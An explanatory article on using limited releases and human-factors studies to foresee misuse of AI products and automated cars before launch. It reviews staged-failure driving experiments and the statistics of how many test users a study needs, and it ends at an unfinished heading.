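# Limited releases and human-factors studies: finding out before launch how people will misuse an AI product

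## What counts as misuse, and why designers fail to foresee it

Limited releases and human-factors studies are two ways to find out before full launch how people will misuse a product. In a limited release, the maker gives the product to a small group and watches how they use it. In a human-factors study, researchers have people try the product, or an imitation of it, and record where they go wrong. Human factors is the applied science, rooted in psychology, of how people work with machines. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have relied on human-factors studies for decades, and AI companies now use both methods.

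OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, an early large language model, shows why a maker might want to find out before launch how people will misuse its product. In June 2020 the company began letting outside developers build on the model. It had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018 and expected political disinformation and, with a later code-writing model, malware. It worried most about long misleading articles, so it capped the length of text that customers could generate, but the cap had little effect on violations of its rules. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), staff later stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

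### One word, several meanings

GPT-3's spammers misused it deliberately, but much of the older research on misuse concerns people who meant no harm. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories, two of which are use and misuse. "Use" means that the operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. "Misuse" means over-reliance, where the operator stops monitoring the automation properly or lets it bias a decision. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused their automated navigation system in this sense. They didn't step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

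"Disuse" means failing to use automation that would have helped, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which can become frequent when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a dangerous condition arises on one occasion in a thousand. An alarm that catches every case, but goes off wrongly on one in a hundred of the other occasions, will produce about ten false alarms for each true one, and people will learn to ignore it. "Abuse", the last of the four, occurs when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the person left in charge of it.

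AI companies often mean something else by misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that fits this definition, in which scammers who used ChatGPT approached American men in their 40s in medical professions, often by replying to their social media posts about golf. The ship's crew would not count. Shah and colleagues have a separate category of "mistakes", but they define it by what the AI system failed to realise about its output, not by what the user failed to check.

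Misuse, in the broad sense, is any use outside what the maker intended or what is safe, whether it comes from error, over-trust or ill intent. Malicious misuse is the deliberate use of a product to cause harm. Over-reliance is trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, for example by passing on its output without checking it. Both can ruin a launch. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that people who rely on an AI assistant for work beyond its abilities can do worse than they would have done alone. They add that a person may know that language models invent facts and still miss an invented fact when short of time.

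### Use error and foreseeable misuse

Safety engineers use terms that place less blame on the user. One is "use error", which can occur without anyone being careless. According to MedDeviceGuide, the international usability standard for medical devices defines it as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result than intended.

*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example, though from a car. The researchers tested a BMW 740d on roads around Düsseldorf for the Dutch research institute TNO. The car has a mode that takes over the driving in slow motorway queues and lets the driver attend to other things. Seconds after one test driver engaged it, the traffic ahead sped away and the car issued a warning to take back control. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. In this mode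 the pedal works only if the driver is holding the steering wheel, and his hands were only touching it. He gripped the wheel and drove off. The car had behaved as its manual described and as the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping allows. Pressing the accelerator was the obvious thing to do with a gap opening ahead, but it was still a use error.

The companion term is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which EU machinery law requires manufacturers to consider, according to KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*. Electropedia's entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), part of the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend "but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Two notes in the version that Serbia's standards institute publishes, ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, specify that the term covers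 professionals as well as lay users and that the misuse can be intentional.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues, who work with the car industry's standard for hazards in systems that function as designed, divide misuse into direct and indirect. Direct misuse can set off dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city street where the car does not react to pedestrians. Indirect misuse makes a hazard harder to survive once it arises, typically because the driver has looked away when the system requires attention. They leave out "abuse", meaning use of the car by someone incapable of driving it when necessary, because they consider it too unpredictable for statistics. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" differently, applying it to the conduct of designers.

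These boundaries determine which behaviour a maker has to test. The consultancy Johner Institute gives the example of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms because they keep distracting people. It classes this as "abnormal use", a category that also includes sabotage and gross negligence. Medtec China reports that makers may leave abnormal use out of usability tests under both American and international guidelines, but the American regulator limits the term to abuse and sabotage, while the international standard covers a much wider range of intentional acts. Under the wider definition, a maker could leave the technician's behaviour out of its tests. Yet silencing an alarm that keeps going off is highly predictable, and a maker who took "reasonably foreseeable" literally would have to plan for it.

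### The written list

The usual first step takes little effort. Early in development, a team lists the ways people might misuse the product and decides what to do about each.

*Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) sets out 155 main yes-or-no questions for developers of cars that can drive themselves on motorways or park themselves. The code came out of L3Pilot, an EU-funded research project whose 34 partners included 13 carmakers. One question is whether developers have described all reasonably foreseeable mistakes and misuse cases in the interaction between driver and car, and its sub-questions cover intentional misuse as well as honest mistakes. One example of foreseeable misuse, which the code takes from a draft safety standard, is mode confusion, in which the driver thinks the function is on when it is off.

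Drivers will not use a function they do not trust, but they may misuse it without meaning to if they trust it too much, so developers also have to establish whether users over-trust it. Another question is whether anyone is studying the function's long-term effects on driving skill, trust and misuse. Cao and colleagues name loss of skill and growing over-trust as the main long-term risks.

The Code of Practice for Automated Driving is sensible, but its limits are fairly plain. A "no" can be an acceptable answer to one of its questions, provided that the developers record their reason. Wolter, Caccia Dominioni and colleagues, who worked on the section about drivers, recommend in *Human–Vehicle Integration in the Code of Practice for Automated Driving* (2020) that independent evaluators with human-factors experience take part. They also note that only some questions have accepted pass marks,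 while others depend on general norms or expert opinion. A developer who has investigated trust can truthfully answer "yes" to the question about it, whatever the investigation found.

Cao and colleagues assign the question about misuse cases to the definition phase, the first of five, before there is a finished function for drivers to try. They leave the questions about over-trust and long-term effects to final validation and the period after production starts. Elsewhere in the code, they tell developers to test the function under foreseeable misuse and to keep monitoring real users after the sale, so they evidently did not think a list would be enough.

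An analysis done on paper can also be wrong about how the product works. Before their road tests, van der Ploeg and colleagues worked through the BMW's manual and charted each step at which a driver might misunderstand the car. They took the manual to mean that the car would switch automatically from a hands-on mode to a hands-off mode when conditions allowed, and they analysed that transition. On the road, the display only showed that the hands-off mode was ready, and the car switched modes when the driver let go of the wheel.

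### Why lists fall short

Better drafting would fix some of this. Four difficulties would remain.

Designers fail to foresee misuse because they know the product too well. Someone who has spent two years on a takeover system knows that the driver must grip the wheel, and will find it hard to imagine a driver who doesn't know this. Many car safety experts have also had advanced training in handling a vehicle, which makes them poor stand-ins for customers. Researchers therefore prefer naive participants, meaning test users who have no inside knowledge of the product and haven't been warned that it will fail.

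*Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* (Galaske, Farid and Bengler, 2014) examined whether experts can still judge how dangerous a failure would be, even if they cannot play the part of the ordinary driver. Controllability, in car safety, is the share of drivers who can avert harm when a system fails. The study, done at BMW in Munich, recruited 19 employees who had worked on earlier controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance. Everyone drove the same course in a simulator and met four critical situations, then the same four again without being told of the repeat. In two of the situations, the steering assistance failed and pulled the car to the right on a straight road. In the other two, a warning sounded for an obstacle ahead while the driver was busy with a visual search task on the car's screen, and oncoming traffic left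 braking as the only way out. After each situation, the driver rated how serious it had been.

The spread of ratings differed significantly between experts and novices in only one of the eight situations, so there is little evidence that experts agreed with one another more closely. Experts' ratings also shifted with repetition about as much as novices' did. The experts' median rating was more severe in all eight situations, but significantly so in only three. Galaske and colleagues conclude that an expert review of this kind needs at least as many people as a study with naive participants.

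The study undermines the hope that a handful of specialists can replace a larger group of ordinary drivers, but its result is easy to overstate. Participants rated situations they had just driven through, so the study did not test whether experts can foresee misuse from a desk. It also used agreement as a proxy for accuracy and did not compare the ratings with an independent measure of danger. The novices came from the area around BMW's development centre and had been told the aim of the study, so they were less naive than real customers. The experts' harsh ratings are also slight evidence against the idea that designers are complacent.

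Users also change their behaviour over weeks, while a list tends to describe how they behave on the first day. The BMW's display shows that the self-driving mode is "ending soon", with no countdown. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suspect that a driver who has seen this message many times will feel no urgency when it matters.

Some harms are rare because they need a coincidence. For the accelerator to fail the driver near Düsseldorf, the queue of traffic had to be slow enough for him to engage the system, and then it had to pull away within seconds while his hands rested lightly on the wheel. Other drivers in the same tests took back control without trouble when they didn't urgently need a pedal. The researchers had written down beforehand that the car might register a driver's attempt to take over and not accept it, but they hadn't identified the circumstance that would cause this. They think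 their test plan probably missed other such circumstances, and they leave open how anyone could find them all.

Finally, hostile users adapt. Shah and colleagues call it naive to assume that outsiders cannot get a model to do harm because a company's own testers could not, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. They recommend giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, and keeping them separate from the people who built those safeguards so that the two groups do not share blind spots. Even then, hostile users change their methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably of Russian origin, that had returned after earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. IT Brew (2025) reported that some users had begun deleting em-dashes from their text by hand to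 hide that an AI had written it.

### What is real in each kind of test

Makers who want more than a list of misuses have to watch people use the product or study records of its use. The methods differ in how much of the situation is real. Realism generally makes a finding more believable, but a real failure may take a long time to appear and can hurt someone.

| Method | Users | Product | Failure |
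|---|---|---|---|
| Staged failure in a simulator | Real | Simulated | Simulated; experimenters trigger it |
| Staged failure on a test track | Real | Real, or a hidden person plays its part (a "Wizard-of-Oz" study) | Staged under controlled conditions |
| Field trial: ordinary users borrow the product for days or months | Real | Real | Real, if one occurs |
| User test for a regulator | Real | Real or nearly final | Real use errors in a simulated setting |
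| Controlled experiment with an AI system | Real | Real or scripted | Often an error that experimenters plant |
| Deployment simulation: replaying past conversations with an unreleased model | Real, but recorded earlier | Real | Real model output that reaches no user |
| Simulated users | Simulated by an AI model | Real | Real model output that reaches no person |
| Staged release: access for successively larger groups | Real | Real | Real |

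## Staging product failures in simulators and on test tracks

A staged failure is a fault or limit of a product that experimenters trigger on purpose to see how users respond. Few drivers ever have a tyre lose its tread at motorway speed, but experimenters can stage this in a simulator for a hundred drivers, on the same stretch of road and at almost the same speed.

Staged failures also reveal over-reliance, which is hard to see while a product works. A driver who has stopped supervising the car can look for half an hour just like one who is ready to step in, until the car makes a mistake. Some researchers plant wrong answers in the output of AI systems for the same reason.

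### How to stage a failure

One of the best-documented examples is a study of tyre failure, with no automation involved. Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers had been losing their treads relatively often, and the US government wanted to know how drivers react when this happens. *Investigation of Driver Reactions to Tread Separation Scenarios* (Ranney, Heydinger and colleagues, 2003) describes the resulting experiment in the National Advanced Driving Simulator at the University of Iowa. The driver sat in a real Jeep Cherokee cab inside a large dome that could slide 20 metres forwards or sideways and turn most of the way round, so that the driver felt braking and cornering.

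Researchers first choose a failure, which should be serious but give an ordinary person a fair chance of coping, since they would learn nothing about the people from a failure nobody could handle. Ranney and colleagues chose the complete loss of tread from a rear tyre at 75 miles per hour on a straight road. They first cut into the tyres of an actual vehicle with a box knife, drove it at 70 to 75 miles per hour until the tread came off, and recorded the noise. In the simulator, speakers behind the driver played four seconds of this recording while the cab shook. The simulated vehicle then handled as it would with a bare tyre.

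Experimenters then need naive participants. Ranney and colleagues advertised in local newspapers and turned away anyone who had taken part in a simulator study in the past year. They scheduled 119 people, of whom 108 completed the experiment, spread evenly over three age groups between 18 and 65.

Participants also need a cover story that doesn't reveal the planned failure. The researchers told the Iowa drivers that the simulator was new and that they wanted to know how realistic it felt. The story was good because it was dull and partly true, and it encouraged people to drive normally.

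On a test track, the experimenters have to hide the props as well. Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes how Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute did this. Drivers believed they were assessing the comfort of a new car, and the obstacle stayed in a tent beside the track until an experimenter carried it into the lane. In *Do you trust me?*, a study on a test road in Virginia, the experimenter in a lead car pulled over, waited until the participant had driven out of sight, and put a box in the road.

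Participants next practise using the vehicle. The Iowa drivers spent five minutes practising lane changes and braking, then about ten minutes on a motorway at rising speeds. Without this practice, the experimenters would partly have measured how people cope with an unfamiliar vehicle. When the product is automated, a period without failures also gives people time to start relying on it. Wiggerich's drivers followed another car for about 30 minutes before anything went wrong.

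The experimenters then trigger the failure without warning and keep quiet. In Iowa, an experimenter in the back seat spoke only if the driver had not responded after 15 seconds, which happened with 37 of the 108 drivers. Many participants noticed the noise, looked around briefly and kept driving.

The simulator measured the driver's response by logging steering, braking, speed and rotation, while cameras filmed the driver's face. Ranney and colleagues counted a driver as having lost control if the vehicle ever rotated faster than 15 degrees per second. This matched what they saw on the video in 214 of 216 drives, and in the other two the driver lost control briefly and recovered.

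The session ends with an interview and a debriefing. Interviews can reveal beliefs that don't show in behaviour, but participants already know how the failure turned out when they answer. In the debriefing, the experimenters explain the study's real purpose. Ranney and colleagues also asked participants not to discuss the study for about a month, because anyone who talked about it could have spoiled the surprise for other drivers.

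### Why only the first failure is a surprise

After the first tyre failure, Ranney and colleagues revealed the main purpose of the study to each driver, warned that a tyre would fail again, and ran another drive of about two minutes. Drivers lost control in 55% of the unannounced failures and 20% of the announced ones.

Each participant drove one of three simulated vehicles, with 36 people per vehicle. The vehicles differed in understeer, a car's tendency to run wide in a bend unless the driver turns the wheel further. A car with little understeer is more likely to spin when a rear tyre loses its grip.

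| Simulated vehicle | Lost control, failure unannounced | Lost control, failure announced |
|---|---|---|
| Most understeer | 17% | 3% |
| Medium understeer | 50% | 19% |
| Least understeer | 97% | 39% |

The warning changed what drivers did as well as how quickly they did it. When the failure was unannounced, nobody braked first. Two-thirds steered first, and the rest did nothing until the experimenter spoke. When drivers expected the failure, 58% braked first, and 94% of those came to a controlled stop.

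The announced failure always came second, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of having already been through one failure. Specific advice seems to have made little difference. Half of the drivers were told before the announced failure to keep straight, brake gradually and then pull off the road, and they lost control about as often as the other half.

The cause hardly matters to someone designing a test. A participant who has experienced one failure is no longer naive, so averaging over several failures per person would probably make the product look safer than it is. Ranney and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about track tests in which drivers know what is coming.

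Each participant can therefore be genuinely surprised only once, so the method takes a lot of time and staff for each observation. Wiggerich's institute used a test track, three experimenters and about 35 minutes of driving per person to observe an event that lasted a few seconds. These studies are usually small, often with about 20 drivers per group, the number an industry code of practice recommends.

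### Obstacles on a test track

The Iowa drivers controlled the vehicle themselves. With supervised automation, the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches and remains responsible, so a driver who sees a hazard may wait for the car to deal with it. Volvo looked for this problem on a test track near Gothenburg. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses 76 of these drivers in more detail.

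The 76 drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself behind another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour. They had all learned beforehand that the system had limits, such as objects in the lane, and that they had to step in when necessary. Sixty of them had learned this in detailed classroom training. On the track, a message told them to watch the road if they looked away for too long or too often. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved out of the lane and revealed either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead, and the Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

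Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce the crash rate. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go. The crash rate was also almost the same for the bag of rubbish (13 out of 46) and the inflatable car (eight out of 30), which suggests that drivers did not hit the bag simply because they had sensibly decided to drive over it.

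Pipkorn and colleagues found that all 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into an inflatable car without steering has an obvious reason to say that they trusted the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association only. The same doubt applies to the interviews, in which 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour, which is a better clue because there was not yet any outcome to rationalise.

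A car can check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking, and European rules already required a warning when hands had been off the wheel for more than 15 seconds. Most of these drivers would have passed both checks in the seconds before the obstacle, but they did not understand that they had to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or leave no doubt that the driver is in charge.

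Volvo's experiments had no group that drove manually up to the same obstacle, so the situation may simply have been too hard. Wiggerich's study included a manual group. It used a very similar manoeuvre at 60 kilometres per hour, with a Tesla Model 3 and 39 drivers who had no experience of driver assistance. Twenty used Tesla's Autopilot and 19 drove the same car manually. Three of the Autopilot drivers hit the target and none of the manual drivers did.

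That difference is not statistically significant, but the near misses show the same pattern. Half of the Autopilot drivers came within one second of a collision, while no manual driver did. On average, the smallest margin was 1.3 seconds with Autopilot and 3.8 seconds without it. Some of this gap may come from the set-up, because the experimenters had set Autopilot to its shortest following distance, whereas manual drivers chose their own distance and may have left more room. Even so, the manual drivers' record shows that ordinary people can handle this kind of obstacle when they are driving themselves.

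### Steering faults in real traffic

A test track has no other traffic, and participants know that the researchers have arranged everything on it. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* (Witt, Raisch and colleagues, 2023) describes how BMW instead imitated a hands-free system in traffic on motorways around Phoenix, Arizona. "Level 2" is the industry's term for automation that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision.

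The engineers took an ordinary BMW with lane-keeping assistance and switched off the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. A specially trained safety driver in the passenger seat had a set of driving-school pedals and, beside the seat, switches whose purpose was hidden. One switch made the car drift out of its lane towards the right-hand shoulder. The safety driver used it only at predefined spots and when no vehicle or debris was in the way.

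Of the 20 participants, eight used driver assistance regularly and 12 had never used it. Each experienced two drifts, the first with an urgent warning and the second without one. Videos of two drivers were missing, which left 18 for analysis. They reacted within 417 to 1,435 milliseconds of the first sideways movement, and all controlled both drifts. Several put a wheel over the lane marking. Some reacted so strongly that the safety driver helped stabilise the car, but nobody swerved or came close to a crash.

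Drivers reacted faster when the drift came with a warning. The drift with a warning always came first, so drivers had already experienced one fault when they met the silent one, which would normally have made them quicker. The benefit of the warning may therefore be larger than measured. Because of this order, BMW also never observed a silent drift that was a complete surprise.

The interviews were less reassuring. Eight of the 18 drivers wrongly thought that the system, rather than the driver, was responsible for driving. Four thought they did not have to monitor the road constantly. Seven of the eight who were wrong about responsibility had never used such systems before, and Witt and colleagues infer that drivers' understanding may improve with use. This is possible, but the study compared different people and did not follow anyone over time. People who choose to use driver assistance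 several times a month may have understood it better from the start.

The most important limit of the study is that the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention. Witt and colleagues sensibly did this to measure how controllable the fault was without variation in the drivers' state. But the obvious misuse of a hands-free system is to stop watching the road, and the study provides no evidence about what happens then. Good reactions from attentive drivers do not show that the product is safe to sell to people who believe the car is responsible.

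Witt and colleagues also suggest that drivers react instinctively to an immediate threat, whoever they think is in charge. Volvo's results are hard to reconcile with this as a general rule, probably because the two failures feel different. A car that drifts out of its lane is visibly doing something wrong, and a driver can correct it almost by reflex. In Volvo's experiments, the car kept driving smoothly towards the obstacle, just as it would if it were about to brake. Drivers will therefore seem to supervise well if a study tests only steering faults, and badly if it tests only obstacles.

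### Testing a system that does not exist yet

Volvo's track experiments used the Wizard-of-Oz method, with a safety driver in the back seat secretly standing in for the automation. The method lets researchers observe misuse early, while the design is still easy to change, and imitate automation more reliable than any they could build at the time.

For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues created an elaborate illusion in a Renault Espace. They put a dummy steering wheel and pedals in the back of the car. A television showed the participant a live view of the road, and a plywood board hid the professional driver in front. The dummy wheel turned in time with the real one.

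The eight participants were professional driving assessors who knew about the set-up, and they generally kept watching the traffic even when the imitation system allowed them not to.

The method's weak point is its reliance on a human wizard. One of the four experimenters in the Espace made non-urgent requests for participants to take back control noticeably more often than the others did. A human is also likely to drive more smoothly and sensibly than early software, so participants may come to trust a product that is better than the one customers will get.

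Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, used the method to study misuse directly. In 2022, 16 drivers each drove a modified Volvo XC90 on a city motorway in Gothenburg. The car had two modes. One was Volvo's real supervised system, which was always available. The other imitated an unsupervised system, which would let drivers attend to other things but only worked on certain stretches of road. When a driver switched on the imitation system, a wizard in the back seat took over the driving and a second wizard operated the display.

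The researchers did not stage a fault. They explained both modes beforehand, asked the drivers to think aloud for about 45 minutes on the road, and interviewed them afterwards. They then compared the video with what each driver had said, and counted 64 errors:

- 37 errors of commission, meaning actions that were wrong or unnecessary, such as trying to switch on the unsupervised mode where it wasn't available. Five drivers made all of these.
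- 25 cases of mode confusion, among eight drivers. Some let go of the wheel in the supervised mode.
- Two errors of omission, in which drivers did not respond properly to a request to take back control. They moved their hands on the wheel when they should have pressed its buttons.

Each driver used two displays, an older one with known ambiguities and a new one that the researchers had designed to be clearer. Drivers made 31 errors with the old display and 33 with the new one. Novakazi and colleagues trace most of the errors to beliefs that drivers already held. One driver wanted to use the unsupervised mode in the city after reading that it worked well there, although the briefing had limited it to motorways.

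This is useful evidence that a better display will not remove every kind of misuse, but the numbers need careful interpretation. There were so few drivers that one or two could have shifted the totals considerably. The researchers also assigned each error to a single cause, though they acknowledged that the causes overlap. Some of the confusion was harmless, as when drivers kept watching the road in a mode that did not require it.

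### Failure as training

Instructions do little to reduce over-reliance, but experiencing failures might do more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this idea with a simulated control system in which a computer aid diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. Staged failures can therefore reduce over-reliance as well as detect it.

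The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023) studied sixteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead. Each person drove a simulator four times, about a week apart, and every drive included five situations that tested the system. One group met only routine situations, such as a slow vehicle ahead, while the other also met rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes. A survey after each drive measured how well people understood the system.

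Participants who encountered rare situations understood the product better after the first session and stayed ahead through the fourth. The group that encountered routine situations needed all four sessions to reach the level the first group reached after one. This is encouraging for a maker introducing a new product, because a single well-chosen session might replace weeks of ordinary use.

The advantage persisted for about three weeks, but the group kept meeting rare situations in every session, so the study did not test whether people remember the lesson once the failures stop. The survey measured knowledge of one system, so it did not establish how far the benefit carries over to other systems or to how people drive. Someone can know that cruise control may miss a vehicle between lanes and still react late when it does, and the Volvo drivers who crashed had also received correct information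 about their car's limits. The AAA Foundation adds that exposing new owners to the same situations on real roads may be neither practical nor safe.

### Whether it matters that nobody can get hurt

A crash in a simulator can't hurt anyone, so people may take less care, or respond more slowly, than they would with their lives at risk. The simulator may also leave out sensations that would alert a driver in a real car.

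The tread-separation study has drawn criticism of this kind. Carr, Rucoba and colleagues, in *Control Loss Following Simulated Tire Tread Belt Detachment*, point out that most of the drivers did not realise a tyre had failed, contrary to real-world findings. Ranney and colleagues had already acknowledged that some real tread separations are louder and more violent than the one they recorded, because the loose tread strikes the bodywork, and that more drivers might respond actively on a real road.

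The criticism is a good reason not to treat the 55% as a forecast of how many real drivers would lose control, but it weakens the comparison between vehicles less. If the vehicles had differed only because drivers didn't know what had happened, the differences should have disappeared once the experimenters announced the failure. They shrank, but the vehicle with the least understeer was still the worst by a wide margin. Simulators are generally more reliable for ranking designs than for predicting accident rates.

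Studies that compare simulators with roads suggest that simulators may exaggerate how slowly people react. For a maker, this is safer than the opposite error. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite work by Eriksson and colleagues (2017) in which drivers took back control faster on the road than in a simulator. BMW's follow-up experiment fits this pattern, since drivers corrected a drift sooner when the car was close to another object.

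Other differences that look like simulator effects may have another cause. In several simulator studies, people drove worse for a while after using automation. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues looked for the same problem in 17 drivers on a test track and found little of it. The setting could be responsible, but a more likely reason is that these drivers got the takeover request at a different point relative to the hazard.

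The failure to supervise, however, also occurs outside simulators. Volvo's and Wiggerich's participants were in real cars moving at real speed, and some still drove into the obstacle. They may have assumed that no researcher would let them come to harm, and Pipkorn and colleagues accept that it is hard to make such tests more realistic without an unethical risk of injury. But Wiggerich's manual drivers, who had an experimenter sitting beside them, could have made the same assumption, and they all avoided the target.

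## How many people a pre-launch test needs

Whether the usual 20 or so drivers per group are enough depends on what the maker wants to know. A small test can reveal that a problem exists, because one user who makes a mistake proves that people can make it. Measuring how common the mistake is, or showing that it is rare, takes far more people, sometimes more than anyone can recruit.

### The chance of seeing a problem at least once

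Suppose a fraction p of users would run into a certain problem during a test. Each user then has a 1 − p chance of avoiding it. If the test has n users who behave independently, the chance that they all avoid the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A test with 15 users, a conventional number for medical devices, has a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Raising the chance to 95% takes 29 users. If the problem affects one user in a hundred, a test with 15 users has only a 14% chance of revealing it, and raising the chance to 95% takes 299 users.

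These figures assume that the experimenter notices every problem that occurs. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, point out that a problem can occur in a test without the experimenter noticing it. If experimenters miss half of all occurrences, p falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the chance of finding the problem with 15 users drops from 79% to 54%.

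### Are five users enough?

Nielsen and Landauer applied the same formula to whole lists of problems. They analysed 11 studies of user interfaces, five with test users and six in which evaluators inspected the interface for faults. Here p is the share of all the problems that an average person reveals. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) gives a typical value of 31% for p, which means that five users reveal about 85% of the problems.

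His advice was more careful than his title. He recommended that a company with the budget for 15 users run three tests of five users and improve the design after each, since a fix may fail or create a new problem. He also limited the formula to users who are alike and use the product in similar ways. Testing this way is sensible for improving a design but is a poor basis for declaring a product safe.

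The 31% is an average over very different products. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, p ranged from 12% to 58%, and at 12% five users would find only 47% of the problems. The product with the lowest value was a suite of office software. Fifteen users revealed 145 problems in it, but 76 of these problems each affected only one user, so further users would probably have revealed more. When the consultancy UIE tested an online music shop, the first five users revealed only 35% of an estimated 600 or more problems. UIE calculated that finding them all would take 90 tests.

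How many problems a test finds also depends on which users happen to be in it. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of 20 found 95%. A company that tests five people once can't tell whether they found nearly all of the problems or only about half.

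The average also hides how many rare problems a small test misses. If half of a product's problems each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%, the average is still 31%, but five users would find about 54% of the problems, not 85%. They would find nearly all of the common ones and about a tenth of the rare ones. Testing 15 users would raise the total only to 63%. Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are harder to find than others, but a single average fitted their data well enough for practical purposes.

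So five users are enough to find the mistakes that most people make, which is often what a designer needs early on. Nielsen and Landauer weighed the cost of testing against the savings from better software and estimated that the best number of test users was seven for a small project and 20 for a very large one. Where a missed problem could injure someone, finding it is worth more, so larger tests are justified.

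### Twenty drivers out of twenty

Carmakers want to know whether nearly all drivers can cope, not just whether some driver can fail. ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), a voluntary code for driver assistance systems, offers three ways to reach a final proof of controllability: a panel of experts, a test with naive participants, or a recommendation from the development team. For the test, it suggests that 20 out of 20 participants must cope.

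The number comes from a short calculation. If only 85% of all drivers could control the failure, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all succeed would be 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%. This is below the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion that researchers conventionally accept, so if all 20 succeed, they conclude that more than 85% of drivers could control the failure. But a perfect score is still compatible with about one driver in seven losing control.

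All 18 drivers controlled both drifts in the BMW study on motorways around Phoenix, but that result narrowly misses even this standard, because 0.85¹⁸ is 5.4%. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), also from BMW, shows that 19 out of 19 would be just enough. It applies the same reasoning to American guidelines on driver distraction, which require 21 of 24 participants (88%) to pass. That result supports a claim about only some 70% of drivers.

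The 20-driver test can also reject a good product. If 99% of drivers can control a failure, the chance that all 20 participants do so is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the product fails the test 18% of the time. The BMW paper suggests testing 59 drivers and allowing up to four failures. The risk of passing a product that only 85% can control is about the same under both rules, but good products do much better under the larger one:

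| Share of all drivers who can cope | Chance of passing with 20 out of 20 | Chance of passing with at least 55 out of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 5% |
| 90% | 12% | 28% |
| 95% | 36% | 83% |
| 99% | 82% | Over 99% |

Adding drivers after a failure gives a product a second chance to pass. A company that sees one crash among 20 drivers will be tempted to test ten more, because a test designed from the start for 30 drivers can tolerate one failure. If only 85% of drivers can cope, a company that tests 20 and adds ten more after a single failure will pass the product 6.6% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. The BMW paper therefore advises researchers to fix both the number of participants and the acceptable number of failures in advance.

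Stricter standards quickly become impractical to test. To support a claim of 90% controllability, 29 drivers must all succeed; a 95% claim requires 59 drivers, and a 99% claim requires 299. The BMW paper calls studies with more than 100 participants unworkable and recommends expert assessment instead. However, the results of Galaske and colleagues suggest that assessment by a few specialists is a weak substitute for a test with 299 drivers.

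Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, consider giving each test a safety score instead of a pass or fail, and showing that the average is no more than a small margin below an agreed threshold. With a margin of a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, they calculate that this takes between 156 and 397 tests, depending on how much risk of error the regulator accepts. Halving the margin raises the range to between 620 and 1,580. They also suggest that the conventional 5% risk of approving an unsafe system may be too high for road safety. A good average can still hide a minority of drivers who do very badly.

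### What to conclude when nothing goes wrong

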